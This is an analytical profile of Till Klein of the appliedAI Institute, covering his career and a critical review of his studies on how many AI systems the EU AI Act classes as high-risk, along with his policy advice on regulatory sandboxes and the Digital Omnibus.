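# Till Klein: career and work on the EU AI Act at appliedAI

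## Career from medical devices and drones to appliedAI

Till Klein is a German industrial engineer and Head of AI Regulation at the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a non-profit company in Munich. He works on the European Union's AI Act, the 2024 regulation that sets duties for AI systems according to the risk they pose, and turns it into training, methods and tools that companies can use. According to the institute's profile of him, the aim is to minimise the time and effort of compliance while promoting the benefits of AI innovation.

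Before moving into AI, Klein worked in medical devices, in drones and as an auditor. Nearly everything public about those years comes from short profiles that he or his employers supplied. The profiles contain almost no dates. They agree with one another, but they probably draw on the same few paragraphs, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are accurate.

### Industrial engineering and a doctorate in Melbourne

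Klein's first degree was in industrial engineering, according to AIDAQ's *Dr Till Klein*, a speaker profile for an event in Berlin. The university and the year are not public. He then worked at a German "hidden champion", a medium-sized company that led the world in its niche. He has not named it. He later recalled wondering there why most companies strive for innovation but only some succeed, and suspecting that the answer lay in how their employees work together.

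In 2013 he moved to Australia to study the question and stayed four years. He earned a doctorate in business from the Centre for Transformative Innovation at Swinburne University of Technology in Melbourne, funded by Swinburne and CSIRO, Australia's national research organisation. His research was part of a larger project on why publicly funded discoveries so often fail to reach the market, and the project's leaders at both institutions were among his supervisors.

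The thesis, *Dynamic determinants of innovation networks along the technology life cycle* (2018), follows the inventors of controlled radical polymerisation, a chemical process for making better polymers. CSIRO's Melbourne branch had invented one version of it. Klein collected the patents and linked any two inventors who had worked on the same one. He mapped these networks for the United States, Australia, a group of European countries, China, and Japan and South Korea together, and then for the whole world. To explain why ties appeared, he used a stochastic actor-oriented model, which treats the change between two snapshots of a network as many small steps, each forming or dissolving a tie, and estimates how much a given factor increases the chance of a new tie. He tested several kinds of closeness: living near each other, having the same employer, having collaborators in common, and working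 under similar institutions.

One earlier study had found that distance between inventors mattered more as an industry aged, and another that it mattered less, but they had looked at different industries in different places. Klein held the technology constant and varied the place. The effect of distance still differed from region to region, so he concluded that location may partly explain why the earlier studies disagreed. Only a shared employer had a strong and steady effect everywhere, as inventors continued to prefer their own colleagues.

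He also tested the "double boom" model, in which activity around a technology first rises because of scientific advances, then falls, and rises again when market demand grows. The United States, Europe, and Japan and South Korea as a group fitted the pattern. Australia had the push from science but no pull from the market, and China followed a different course. Klein therefore advised governments that a decline may be only the end of the first peak, and so a poor time to withdraw support. His findings are based on a single technology and on collaborations that led to a patent.

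Klein is still interested in the themes of his thesis. AIDAQ lists his research interests as economic geography, social networks and innovation management, along with AI. The thesis does not cover AI or product regulation.

### Medical devices, auditing and drones

According to the appliedAI Institute, Klein previously worked in regulatory affairs for medical devices, as a lead auditor for ISO 9001 (the general international standard for quality management), and as head of quality in Intel's drone division. The profiles don't include dates for these jobs or the names of the medical device company and the organization he audited for.

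Klein's job with Intel's drones most likely falls between 2017, when he left Australia, and the end of 2022, by which time he was at appliedAI. He was in Melbourne when Intel bought the German drone maker Ascending Technologies in January 2016 (Vanian, 2016, *Intel Buys Company To Help Prevent Drones From Crashing*). The firm had 75 employees in Krailling, near Munich, according to The Robot Report. Whether Klein worked at that site is unknown.

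All three jobs consist largely of proving things in writing. A regulatory affairs specialist assembles the evidence that a device is safe enough to sell, including its risks, what the designers did about them, the test results, and the instructions users must be given. For most devices that carry more than a slight risk, an outside certifier, called a notified body, then examines the file. This is slow and expensive. In Liebl and Klein's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), a healthcare startup developing software to warn intensive care staff of rising pressure in a patient's brain put the price of certification at €300,000 to €400,000, with a wait of around 12 months before the assessment could begin.

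An auditor examines the company rather than its product. The lead auditor heads a team that reads the company's written procedures, talks to staff and checks a sample of records to see whether people follow the procedures. A head of quality works for the company being audited and has to keep its system of procedures running day to day.

The AI Act asks for much the same from whoever puts a high-risk AI system on the market, and it does so by design. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *CE mark for AI systems*, described the draft law as an extension of product safety law to AI. (The CE mark is the sign by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU requirements.) Four duties have clear forerunners in Klein's earlier trades:

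- Risk management: the company must set up a process for finding and reducing risks, document it and maintain it, as a device maker does.
- Technical documentation: the file on the system must exist before the system goes on sale.
- Quality management: the company needs documented procedures of the kind that an ISO 9001 auditor inspects.
- Conformity assessment: the company itself, or an outside body, checks that the system meets the requirements.

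By late October 2026, quality management was the only area of the AI Act covered by a harmonised standard, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*. A harmonised standard is a technical norm that the EU has officially recognised, and companies that follow one are presumed to comply with the matching part of the law.

The similarity is limited, because high-risk AI systems must also meet requirements on the quality of training data, including checks for bias, which have no equally obvious counterpart in his earlier work with medical devices and drones. The Act also protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and judging whether a program for sorting job applications treats people fairly is different from judging whether a drone flies safely. Klein's background prepared him well for the law's procedures, but less directly for its aim of protecting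 fundamental rights.

### Posts at appliedAI

The date Klein joined appliedAI is not public. At the time of the startup survey of 12 December 2022, he was Team Lead Trustworthy AI at the appliedAI Initiative, the Institute's parent company. His co-author, Andreas Liebl, was the Initiative's managing director. By 27 March 2023, when the Initiative published *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, a study of 106 AI systems, Klein had become Head of Trustworthy AI.

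*Risk Classification Database* (2024), an Institute presentation of 24 September 2024, still listed him under that title, now with an Institute address. Seven weeks later, the slides for his talk *Fairness entlang der KI-Wertschöpfungskette* (2024), at a conference on corporate digital responsibility in Berlin, listed him as Head of AI Regulation. So did *Till Klein*, his OECD profile for the late 2024 summit of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. This suggests that his title changed in the autumn of 2024. It may have changed somewhat earlier, because the contact slide in the September presentation could have been out of date. Another OECD profile, for its expert groups, still lists him as Team Lead.

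Klein may have moved to the Institute and taken his new title at different times. According to the Institute's profile, he was Head of Trustworthy AI at the Initiative, but the September 2024 presentation lists him under that title at the Institute. Alexander Machado has since taken over the post at the Initiative, where he previously headed work on running machine learning systems in production, according to AIDAQ's *Alexander Machado*.

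### The Initiative and the Institute

The two organisations are easy to confuse because they share a name, an origin and a managing director, Liebl. The appliedAI Initiative is a company that helps other companies adopt AI through partnerships, services and training programmes. It began in 2017 and had more than 80 staff by March 2023. It is a joint venture between UnternehmerTUM, an entrepreneurship centre that works with the Technical University of Munich, and IPAI, an AI innovation park in Heilbronn.

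The Institute, founded in 2022, is the Initiative's non-profit subsidiary. Liebl runs it with Frauke Goll. The KI-Stiftung Heilbronn, a non-profit AI foundation, provides at least part of its funding, but the amounts are not public. The Institute publishes its work for anyone, whereas the Initiative works with its partner firms. For example, anyone can use, adapt or sell the Institute's database of classified AI systems for free, as long as they credit the Institute.

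The AI Act imposes costs on the businesses that are the Initiative's partners, and the Initiative has openly expressed concern about it. In his foreword to the 2023 study, Liebl endorsed the goal of trustworthy AI but called the regulation "a systemic disadvantage in the global race for AI leadership". Klein's studies therefore come from a party with an interest in the outcome. This is a reason to look closely at the methods behind their numbers, but not to dismiss them, particularly where the underlying classifications are open to inspection.

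### The AI Act in outline

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and the final text was published on 12 July 2024. A company's duties under the law depend first on its role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. For example, a software company that sells a program for sorting job applications is a provider, and an employer that uses the program is a deployer. Taylor Wessing (2024) explained in a guide for companies that providers of high-risk systems have most of the obligations, while deployers have fewer.

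The second thing that counts is the risk class. The European Commission's *AI Act* page distinguishes four levels:

| Level | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring | Ban |
| High risk | Software that sorts CVs for recruitment | Strict requirements |
| Limited risk | Chatbots | Transparency obligations: people must learn that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal or no risk | Most other systems | No specific duties |

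appliedAI's 2023 study counted only three classes, because the transparency obligations can apply to a high-risk system as well as to a harmless one. They are better understood as an extra duty than as a rung on the ladder.

An AI system can become high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. One is through Annex I, which lists existing EU product safety laws on such things as medical devices, machinery and toys. This applies if the system is a product under one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The 2021 draft defined a safety component as a part that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that software that suggests diagnoses from patient data can fall under both the medical device rules and the AI Act. Klein knew this area from his earlier career.

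A system can also be high-risk under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses including recruitment, education, credit scoring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Classification under this annex depends far more on a system's purpose than on its technology. The same language model may be unregulated when it drafts advertising copy and high-risk when it ranks job applicants. The final Act added an exception for systems that fall within a listed area but pose no significant risk. This exception did not yet exist when Klein and his colleagues classified their first cases. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for Annex I.

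*Self-Service or Not?* (2026), a study of how practitioners sort real systems into these classes, describes the process as "far from straightforward". Most of the Act's requirements apply only to high-risk systems, so the law's cost to the economy depends heavily on how many systems end up in that class.

The Commission estimated the share at 5 to 15% of AI applications in the impact assessment for its 2021 proposal. This forecast was based on the draft and did not account for general-purpose AI, which was added to the text later. Liebl and Klein still compared their own counts with this official figure in both the 2022 survey and the 2023 study.

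## The 2022 startup survey and the 2023 study of 106 AI systems

While the EU institutions were negotiating the AI Act, Klein and Liebl tried twice to find out how many AI systems would be classed as high-risk. They surveyed startups and investors in late 2022, and in March 2023 they published their own classification of 106 systems from everyday business. Axel Voss (2022) had already questioned the Commission's estimate of 5 to 15% in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*. In that March 2022 request, he asked his colleagues in the European Parliament for a substitute assessment, pointing to the draft's "expansive definition" of high-risk systems.

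### The survey of startups and investors

Liebl and Klein surveyed 113 startups in Austria, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden between mid-October and mid-November 2022, then 15 venture capital firms over the following weeks with a separate questionnaire. They asked each startup which risk class its flagship product would fall into. A third chose high-risk, and including those who were unsure brings the share to nearly half, which is why the published range is 33 to 50%. About half of the startups expected the Act to slow their AI development, and 73% of the investors expected European AI startups to become less competitive.

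The survey also found that 45% of the startups considered their system general-purpose, but the definition was very broad. It covered any system with generally applicable functions, such as image recognition or translation, so it included small firms selling image recognition software as well as makers of large language models. Klein commented in the report that regulating general-purpose AI was "a reasonable idea", since most large models came from outside the EU, but he objected that the Commission had never assessed the effects. He also complained that the people writing and discussing AI regulation were "like a bubble inside the AI bubble". Only 60% of the investors had looked at the Act before the survey, and those only superficially.

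Klein presented the results to the European AI Forum in December 2022. According to Science|Business' *The Ecosystem* (2023), he told the audience that most of the investors would put money into other kinds of startups in Europe or into AI startups elsewhere, potentially leaving less for European AI. Investors most often responded to the risk classes by favouring low-risk applications, so he advised startups to find out which class their product fell into. He called the expected slowdown "not surprising" given the added technical and organisational complexity. He also mentioned startups that saw an advantage in the law, for instance because their product was easy to explain. His remarks were more measured than the warning in the report's summary that Europe would "voluntarily limit" its own innovative power.

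Science|Business also found an investor who disagreed. Herman Kienhuis, managing partner of the AI fund Curiosity, did not avoid high-risk applications and thought compliance could be a selling point.

### Weaknesses in the survey figures

The startups classified themselves, using the draft's annexes and a short explanation. About a third had not previously studied the Act, and Liebl and Klein acknowledged that they did not know how well the respondents understood it. The survey's result is also only roughly comparable with the Commission's estimate, because the Commission was estimating a share of all AI applications, whereas the survey counted one flagship product per startup. A share of 33% among startups could therefore be accurate without proving the Commission wrong. *Risky Business Safe Bets*, a later study of 628 German startups by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, used a language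 model for the classification.

The investor result of 73% rests on very few answers. It would equal eleven of 15 firms, but the report lists only 14 respondents for that question, and no whole number out of 14 gives 73%. The questionnaire may also have influenced the answers, because investors read in it that about 38% of startups expected to be high-risk and that another 17% might be. Both figures are higher than the final ones, probably because the startup survey was still running when the investors received their questionnaire.

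The report gives the share of startups considering leaving the EU or giving up AI as 16% in its summary but around 12% in its results section. Both figures cover startups that were only considering these steps. The 16% may be a mix-up with the share of startups that expected the Act to benefit them, which was also 16%. Or the two figures may use different denominators. The 113 startups could choose several answers and gave 142 in total, so 18 answers would be 16% of the startups but just under 13% of the answers. The lower figure is safer to quote because it appears next to the question itself.

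Two other questions were flawed. One defined "neutral impact" as the costs of compliance outweighing the benefits, so a startup that expected the two to balance had no fitting answer. The other asked for a cost estimate directly below the Commission's own figures. About half of the 63 startups that gave an estimate named a sum between €160,000 and €330,000, in line with those figures, but this is weak confirmation because the figures may have influenced the answers.

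### Four questions and 106 systems

For the 2023 study, Liebl and Klein no longer relied on what companies thought of their own products. appliedAI had built a library of AI applications from public sources in a project funded by the German economics ministry. The entries came from ten business functions, such as marketing, purchasing and human resources, that exist in companies of every kind. A working group of appliedAI and several partner companies turned the draft law into four questions:

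1. Is the system an AI system as the law defines it?
2. If so, does it fall within the scope of the law?
3. If so, does the law prohibit it?
4. If not, is it high-risk?

A system that is neither prohibited nor high-risk is low-risk. The classification mainly followed the Commission's April 2021 draft, with notes on where later texts from Parliament and the Council would change a system's classification.

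| Result | Systems | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 19 | 18% | Software that derives a personality profile from an applicant's one-minute video |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% | Sales forecasts for the online retailer Otto |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% | Software that routes customers' calls to the most suitable agent |
| Possibly prohibited | 1 | 1% | Facial recognition and weapon detection at an airport |

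Risk classifications differed sharply between business functions. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk, while 13 of the 14 marketing and sales systems were low-risk. Seven of the ten accounting and finance systems had an unclear classification.

The range of 18 to 58% comes from the 42 unclear cases. The high-risk share is 18% (19 of 106) if all of them are low-risk, and 58% (61 of 106) if all of them are high-risk. Liebl and Klein expected cautious companies to treat unclear systems as high-risk. They also reported from their discussions with the European institutions that most of the unclear cases could be low-risk. The high-risk share would then be close to 18%, slightly above the Commission's range.

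The upper figure is therefore a limit rather than a forecast, and some of the doubts behind it were slight. One unclear case was a chatbot from the food brand Maggi that suggests recipes and explains how to peel a pineapple. It was considered unclear because the draft covered systems that "allocate tasks" according to personal characteristics. Later in the study, Liebl and Klein concluded that private use of a cooking chatbot was probably not high-risk, because users can ignore it without harm.

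The lower figure is also uncertain. appliedAI classed a bank's software for detecting money laundering as high-risk because it assesses whether someone has committed a crime. It classed a similar fraud detector as unclear, because a company that follows its legal duty to look for fraud may not be acting "on behalf of" a law enforcement authority, but the same doubt applies to the bank. Another of the 19 systems detects cyberattacks at an energy organisation, and appliedAI noted that the Council's text of November 2022 would remove it from the high-risk class.

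Liebl and Klein acknowledged that some of the library's descriptions also lacked the detail needed to classify a system clearly, so part of the 40% is due to missing information rather than the law. A company classifying its own system would know much more about it.

### Cameras that inspect trains

One of the unclear systems uses cameras beside a railway line to photograph passing freight trains. Software finds damaged parts, sorts the damage into seven types and alerts the maintenance team. After brief training, the software was right more than 90% of the time.

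The first three questions are easy. The software is an AI system because it is a trained image classifier, it is within scope if someone uses it in the EU, and looking for damaged wagons is not a prohibited practice. The fourth is harder. The draft's list of product safety laws, then called Annex II, covered railways, but the software is not a train, so it could be high-risk only as a safety component.

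If the software misses a dangerous fault, people may get hurt, which is a reason to call it a safety component. But the cameras are not part of the train, and Liebl and Klein considered them separate from the rail system too. They concluded that the answer depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The software is inside if the boundary includes everything that keeps the train safe, but outside if it includes only the train.

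Backup checks complicate matters further, because a software failure may endanger nobody if staff still inspect every wagon by hand. In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023) encountered the same difficulty with three predictive maintenance products, which forecast when a machine will need repair. They pointed out that companies are likely to cut inspections as they come to trust such software. A product could then become a safety component without being changed.

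Whether the train cameras counted as high-risk made little difference, because rail belonged to Section B of the annex and the draft did not apply its high-risk requirements directly to products in that section. The study mentions this in a note but still counts the system among the unclear cases that could raise the high-risk share to 58%.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the EU's 2026 amendment of the Act, narrowed the definition of a safety component. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system now serves a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* adds that systems used solely for convenience, performance optimisation or general assistance are not high-risk. The provider's stated purpose therefore matters more than before. Software sold to catch dangerous faults probably still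 qualifies as a safety component, but there is a better case for excluding software sold to schedule repairs more cheaply.

### The definitions the authors asked for

Liebl and Klein traced more than 80% of the unclear cases to four parts of the draft: law enforcement (13 cases), product safety law (12), employment (5) and critical infrastructure (5). They asked lawmakers to define or explain the terms that made these cases unclear. The 2024 Act met only some of these requests.

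| Term | Request in 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | One European definition instead of national ones | Defined by reference to a 2022 EU directive |
| Safety component | A clear definition that settles the system boundary and whether software alone can count | Defined much as in the draft, with the boundary left open |
| Task | A definition | None |
| On behalf of a law enforcement authority | An explanation of when this applies | No general test, though a recital exempts certain work by tax, customs and anti-money-laundering authorities |
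| Criminal offence | A definition, or a reference to an existing one | No general definition |
| Evidence and fact | Definitions | None |

The Act fully met only one of the study's requests, for a European definition of critical infrastructure. This is not evidence that the study had any influence, because the Council had already proposed the definition in November 2022, four months before the study was published. The request on safety components rested partly on a mistake. The study said that the Commission's first draft did not define the term, but quoted the draft's definition elsewhere. The actual problem was that the definition was hard to apply.

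They also asked for official guidance with examples, and the Commission has since drafted some. *Entwurf der Leitlinien zur Einstufung von Hochrisiko-KI-Systemen*, a summary of the draft by the data law website datenrecht.ch, helps with several of the unclear cases. Under the draft, components that serve only cybersecurity are not high-risk, so neither are the two systems in the study that protect company networks. Assigning work by neutral criteria such as qualifications or availability is not high-risk either, but assigning it by behaviour or personal characteristics is. The call-routing software at the telecoms company Swisscom matched customers with the "best-performing" agents, so it may well be high-risk.

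An internal IBM platform that recommends courses to employees also seems to move into the high-risk class, since the draft guidelines cover systems that match employees with professional development programmes. The European institutions may have been right that most of the unclear cases belong in the lower-risk class, but not all of them do.

### The database of 641 systems

The 106 systems became the first entries in the Risk Classification Database, which appliedAI launched in February 2023. In September 2024, the appliedAI Institute added 535 more from the study by Hauer and colleagues, a team of computer scientists and a legal scholar. Of the 641 systems, almost three in ten are high-risk, and about one in ten has an unclear risk class.

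Hauer and colleagues started with 760 entries from an online map of German AI projects, on which companies and researchers describe their own work. They removed duplicates and entries too vague to judge, which left 535 systems. Two computer scientists and a legal scholar classified each system separately, in batches of 50, and then met to settle their differences. They left 21 systems unresolved, eight of them because of the term "safety component". All three had agreed from the start on 60.5% of the other 514, compared with the 26% expected by chance. Liebl and Klein published no comparable figure for their study.

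The team found 160 high-risk systems, or 31%. Of these, 98 were medical devices, which already faced strict regulation. Without the medical devices, the share falls to 62 out of 416, or 15%, the top of the Commission's range. The result depends heavily on who chose to list a project on the map.

Hauer and colleagues did not think their results confirmed the fear of over-regulation, because 61% of the systems would face no duties. Liebl and Klein had found a smaller share of clearly high-risk systems but were far more worried, because they compared that share with the Commission's forecast and treated legal uncertainty as a burden in itself. Neither sample represents AI in Europe as a whole, so neither can show how much of it the Act regulates.

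The two groups also used "unclear" differently. Hauer and colleagues discarded systems with poor descriptions and argued over the rest until they agreed, which left 4% unresolved. appliedAI kept such systems and marked 40% as unclear. As a result, the sixth of the database that appliedAI classified contains two-thirds of the unclear entries, so it is better to separate the two batches before using the combined figures.

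The database's classifications are also out of date because they do not reflect the Act's later exception for some Annex III systems. The exception matters more for appliedAI's 19 high-risk systems, all of which appear to fall under that annex, than for the 160 from Hauer and colleagues, of which only 25 do. The German map has also changed since Hauer and colleagues received their data in 2019, before the spread of generative AI. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) counted 1,305 projects on it.

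The database also has smaller faults in presentation. The appliedAI Institute used machine translation for some of the text and a language model for the titles and business functions of the newer entries. The list of limitations still includes a statement, evidently carried over from the 2023 study, that the data exclude medicine, although medical devices are the largest high-risk group.

Later research supports the idea behind the database. For *Self-Service or Not?*, Ronald Schnitzer and two colleagues built a web tool that leads users through much the same questions as appliedAI's method. They tested it with 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff, 11 under observation and 67 on their own. The term "safety component" again caused difficulty, partly because it has a different meaning in EU machinery law. Twenty-one of the 67 had difficulty with particular questions, and nine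 named the one about existing product safety law. The researchers measured difficulty and confidence, not how often people reached the right answer, but the results still add to the doubts about the 2022 survey, in which startups had classified themselves with much less help.

Users opened definitions and worked examples most often, while links to the text of the law were the least useful. Schnitzer and his colleagues therefore recommended an official catalogue of classified systems, with the reasoning for each step. The Institute's database is an unofficial forerunner, but it includes written reasons only for appliedAI's own high-risk and unclear cases. For the 535 systems from Hauer and colleagues, it shows the result and the relevant annex.

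## The 2026 startup study and advice to lawmakers

Klein is also project manager of the Bavarian AI Act Accelerator, which helps small and medium-sized companies, startups and public bodies in Bavaria comply with the Act. Bavaria's digital ministry (Bayerisches Staatsministerium für Digitales) is funding it with €1.6 million from December 2024 to December 2026, according to the ministry's press release *KMUs bei der Umsetzung des „AI Act“ der EU unterstützen* (2025). The appliedAI Institute leads the project and works with LMU Munich, the Technical University of Munich and the University of Technology Nuremberg. The project aims to make compliance cheaper and faster and to strengthen AI innovation.

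In its first year the accelerator held more than 40 live training sessions and six networking events, and its staff identified 60 open-source tools for high-risk AI, according to another release, the Bayerisches Staatsministerium für Digitales' *Europaweit einzigartig* (2026). The ministry also said the accelerator had reached around 4,000 "digital decision-makers", but did not explain what "reached" meant. It reported that many participants were complying faster and at lower cost, but gave no figures for the savings. For engineers, the appliedAI Institute for Europe publishes an online guide that takes a hypothetical high-risk system through a complete machine learning pipeline and links engineering techniques to the Act's requirements.

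Gitta Kutyniok, a mathematician at LMU, leads the research. Her team is trying to turn the Act's requirements into formal rules that software can check. In LMU's *Helping companies implement the EU's AI Act* (2025), she said such a system would let companies and testing centres throughout Europe evaluate AI consistently and fairly. By March 2026 the ministry was describing the goal more cautiously, as "(partly) automated" verification.

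Fabian Mehring, the digital minister, called the accelerator a "protective shield" against excessive EU regulation, although it helps companies meet the rules and does not exempt them from any. His remark shows that the ministry behind Klein's next study was publicly campaigning against the burden the study set out to measure.

### How the study classified 628 startups

Klein wrote the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026) with Philip Hutchinson, Akhil Deo and Shahrukh Azhar Ahsan, and all four contributed equally. They classified companies from the Institute's 2024 directory of German AI startups. Companies join the directory by applying or being nominated by partners, mainly venture capital firms and technology companies. According to the study's annex, 69 of the directory's 687 entries were no longer eligible because the companies had closed, been sold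 or moved abroad, but that would leave 618 startups, not the 628 the study reports. The correct number is probably 59, and the team may have mistakenly written 69, the number of startups it could not classify.

The classification had three steps:

1. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with web search looked up each startup and described what its products were for, who used them, how autonomous they were and how they affected people. This produced 2,451 use cases, about four per startup.
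2. Five language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and Mistral, each read the description and a prompt setting out the Act's rules. Each model chose one of seven labels and gave reasons. The label with the most votes won, and a tie went to the lower-risk label.
3. Two human reviewers independently checked the result. If both accepted the label, it stood. Otherwise they discussed the case and chose the class they found most reasonable.

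Each startup then received the class of its riskiest use case.

The winning label did not need an absolute majority, and three of the seven labels were varieties of high-risk. If three models each picked a different high-risk label and the other two picked low-risk, the use case was labelled low-risk despite the majority for high-risk. The reviewers could correct such a result, but most of their corrections moved use cases out of high-risk.

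| Result | Startups | Share of those classified |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 25.4% |
| Transparency obligations only | 147 | 26.3% |
| Low-risk | 270 | 48.3% |
| Unclear | 69 | Excluded |

None of the startups had a prohibited system. Some of the unclear cases depended on facts that companies rarely give on their websites. For example, software that analyses batteries may be high-risk if it performs a safety function, but not if it only extends battery life.

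The headline figure of 25.4% excludes the 69 startups whose risk class was unclear. Of all 628 startups, 22.6% are high-risk if none of those 69 are, and 33.6% if all of them are. Almost all of this range is below the 33 to 50% from the startups' self-assessment in 2022. The two studies covered different countries and different versions of the law, but the gap fits the suspicion that startups overestimated their own risk class.

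Of the 111 startups building generative AI, 66 had only transparency obligations and 14 were high-risk, a smaller high-risk share than in the whole sample. Klein and his co-authors expect transparency obligations to become the usual level of regulation as more companies build on language models.

### Startups and applications are different units

The four authors concluded that the Commission's estimate of 5 to 15% "does not apply to German AI startups". This is true, but the comparison has the same flaw as in the 2022 survey, because the Commission's figure was for applications, while the study counted startups. A startup with four products, one of them high-risk, counts as high-risk in the study, although only a quarter of its applications are.

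The difference could be large enough to remove the disagreement. If each of the 142 high-risk startups had one high-risk use case, these would make up about 6% of the 2,451 use cases. If the startups had the average number of use cases and all of them were high-risk, the share would be about 23%. The true figure could therefore be inside the Commission's range or well above it. The team classified every use case separately, so it could resolve this by publishing the share that are high-risk, but the study reports the distribution only by startup.

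The authors also did not apply the exception for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, because official guidance on it was missing, so their count of high-risk startups is too high by an unknown amount. They expected the Digital Omnibus to make no material difference because they thought it changed the deadlines but not the classification rules. However, the final text of the Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did change those rules by narrowing the definition of a safety component. It also removed machinery from the products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. Some of the robotics startups may now face different duties.

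### What 89.6% accuracy measures

The study puts the accuracy of its classification tool at 89.6%, because the tool's label matched the final one for 501 of the 559 startups. But the reviewers could see the tool's answers, and people tend to accept plausible suggestions, so the figure shows how often they left an answer unchanged rather than how often it was right. In the study by Hauer and colleagues, three people made their classifications separately and at first agreed far less often. The tasks were not identical, but the contrast suggests that a blind test would have produced a lower figure. The startup study acknowledges choosing not to use stronger methods, because its aim was an exploratory map, not a certification.

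The tool first labelled 49 of the 270 low-risk startups as high-risk, but according to the reviewers it never missed a high-risk one. It gave 197 startups a high-risk label in total, and the reviewers overturned 55 of them, more than a quarter. Without these corrections, the study would have reported a high-risk share of 35% instead of 25%. A startup relying on the tool alone could easily prepare for duties it does not have. The reviewers may have found no missed cases because the tool leaned towards high-risk labels, but they may also have examined low-risk labels less sceptically than high-risk ones.

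The models were old when the study came out, so these error rates are a poor guide to how well current models perform. But better models would still have to work from the same sparse website descriptions. Klein and his co-authors concluded that human judgement remains indispensable "for the time being".

They also compared the risk classes with the money startups had raised and found no sign that investors were allowing for compliance costs. The funding data date from July 2024, before the Act entered into force, so they could hardly show a reaction to it. They are more useful for judging what startups can afford. The median startup had raised between €1.4 million and €2.4 million, depending on its risk class. A 2021 study for the Commission estimated that compliance for one high-risk product would cost a company with 50 employees €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year. For a typical startup,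 that is roughly a tenth to a fifth of all the money it has raised.

### Sandboxes as a way for regulators to learn

A startup unsure of its duties under the AI Act could seek an answer in a regulatory sandbox, where it develops and tests its system with an authority. The Act requires every member state to set up a sandbox or share one with others. Lajla Fetic, Demian Niemeyer and Klein set out how sandboxes should work in *How can AI regulatory sandboxes realise their potential under the AI Act?*, a 2025 policy brief from the appliedAI Institute for Europe. They drew on interviews, a legal analysis and existing or planned sandboxes in Zurich, Norway, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Singapore and Bulgaria.

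Fetic, Niemeyer and Klein object to treating sandboxes as a "compliance booster" that gets companies through the formalities faster. They argue that authorities need to learn as much as companies do, because technology changes faster than the rules and supervisors cannot judge systems they have never seen in use. In a sandbox, an authority can watch a new system work with real data and real users, and the company finds out how the rules apply before it has spent too much to change course. Each project should therefore tackle a specific open question instead of checking the whole system, and the outcome does not replace certification.

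Their interviewees included Avisé Labs, a startup developing an early-warning system for patient care. The company faces several problems that faster paperwork would not solve. It needs clinical data and tests in real hospitals to find out how well the system works. It also faces unclear or conflicting demands from medical device law and the AI Act, and supervisors often lack the knowledge to assess such systems.

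The brief sets seven conditions for an effective sandbox:

- Regulators and companies systematically share what they learn.
- Authorities select new and socially useful systems whose legal position is uncertain.
- Authorities decide how much flexibility to allow, from non-binding advice to a promise not to impose certain penalties or a temporary exemption from a legal duty.
- Companies have good reasons to take part, such as a predictable timetable and access to data and computing power.
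- Each project ends with a public report on a standard template.
- Authorities with overlapping powers coordinate, and the unit running the sandbox is separate from the one that enforces the law.
- The sandbox has its own resources, staff from several disciplines and access to outside experts.

The brief separates learning from compliance more sharply than the law does. Fetic, Niemeyer and Klein base their view on Article 57(9), but the same paragraph lists faster access to the EU market as an aim. They also point out that a company can use its sandbox records to speed up a later conformity assessment, which may be the main reason for a small startup to apply.

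Two of their conditions are also in tension. Under the Act, an exit report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree. The three authors would require companies to consent to publishing the key findings before entry, so that one company's experience can help many others. This could put off companies with trade secrets, the group the incentives are meant to attract. To address this, they propose a template with public and confidential sections.

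The Digital Omnibus gave member states another year, until 2 August 2027, to have a sandbox running. It also allows the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising AI, to open one at EU level. The amendments did not require consent to publication or a separation from enforcement.

### Advice on the Digital Omnibus

The Commission presented the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Klein, Niemeyer and Deo advised the EU institutions during the final negotiations in March 2026 in *Input on the AI Omnibus*, which they wrote with their colleagues Wolfgang Fischer and Frauke Goll. The EU adopted the law on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July.

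They advised lawmakers to postpone the deadlines quickly but take more time over the substance, because rushed "quick-fixes" could do more harm than good. They specifically warned against hurrying changes to the product laws in Section A of Annex I. The EU postponed the deadlines and changed the substance at the same time, moving machinery out of Section A and giving the Commission power to limit the Act's requirements where other product laws already offer equal protection.

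They also made five specific recommendations, the first of which covered two sets of deadlines:

| Subject | Recommendation, March 2026 | Law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties | Fixed dates: 2 December 2027 for Annex III, 2 August 2028 for Annex I | The same dates |
| Marking AI-generated content and labelling deepfakes | Delay for everyone until 2 February 2027 | Delay until 2 December 2026, for marking only and only for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |
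| High-risk systems already on the market | Further units of the same type stay exempt unless the design changes significantly; put this in the article itself | Exempt, but the wording on types is only in the explanatory recitals |
| Annex III systems that the provider considers not high-risk | Explain the reasons to prospective deployers instead of registering the system | Shorter registration, no duty to inform prospective deployers |
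| Small organisations | Spell out each relief and extend it to deployers and small public bodies | More reliefs for smaller providers, no comparable set for deployers |
| AI literacy | Abolish the duty, or remove the link to fines | A weaker duty |

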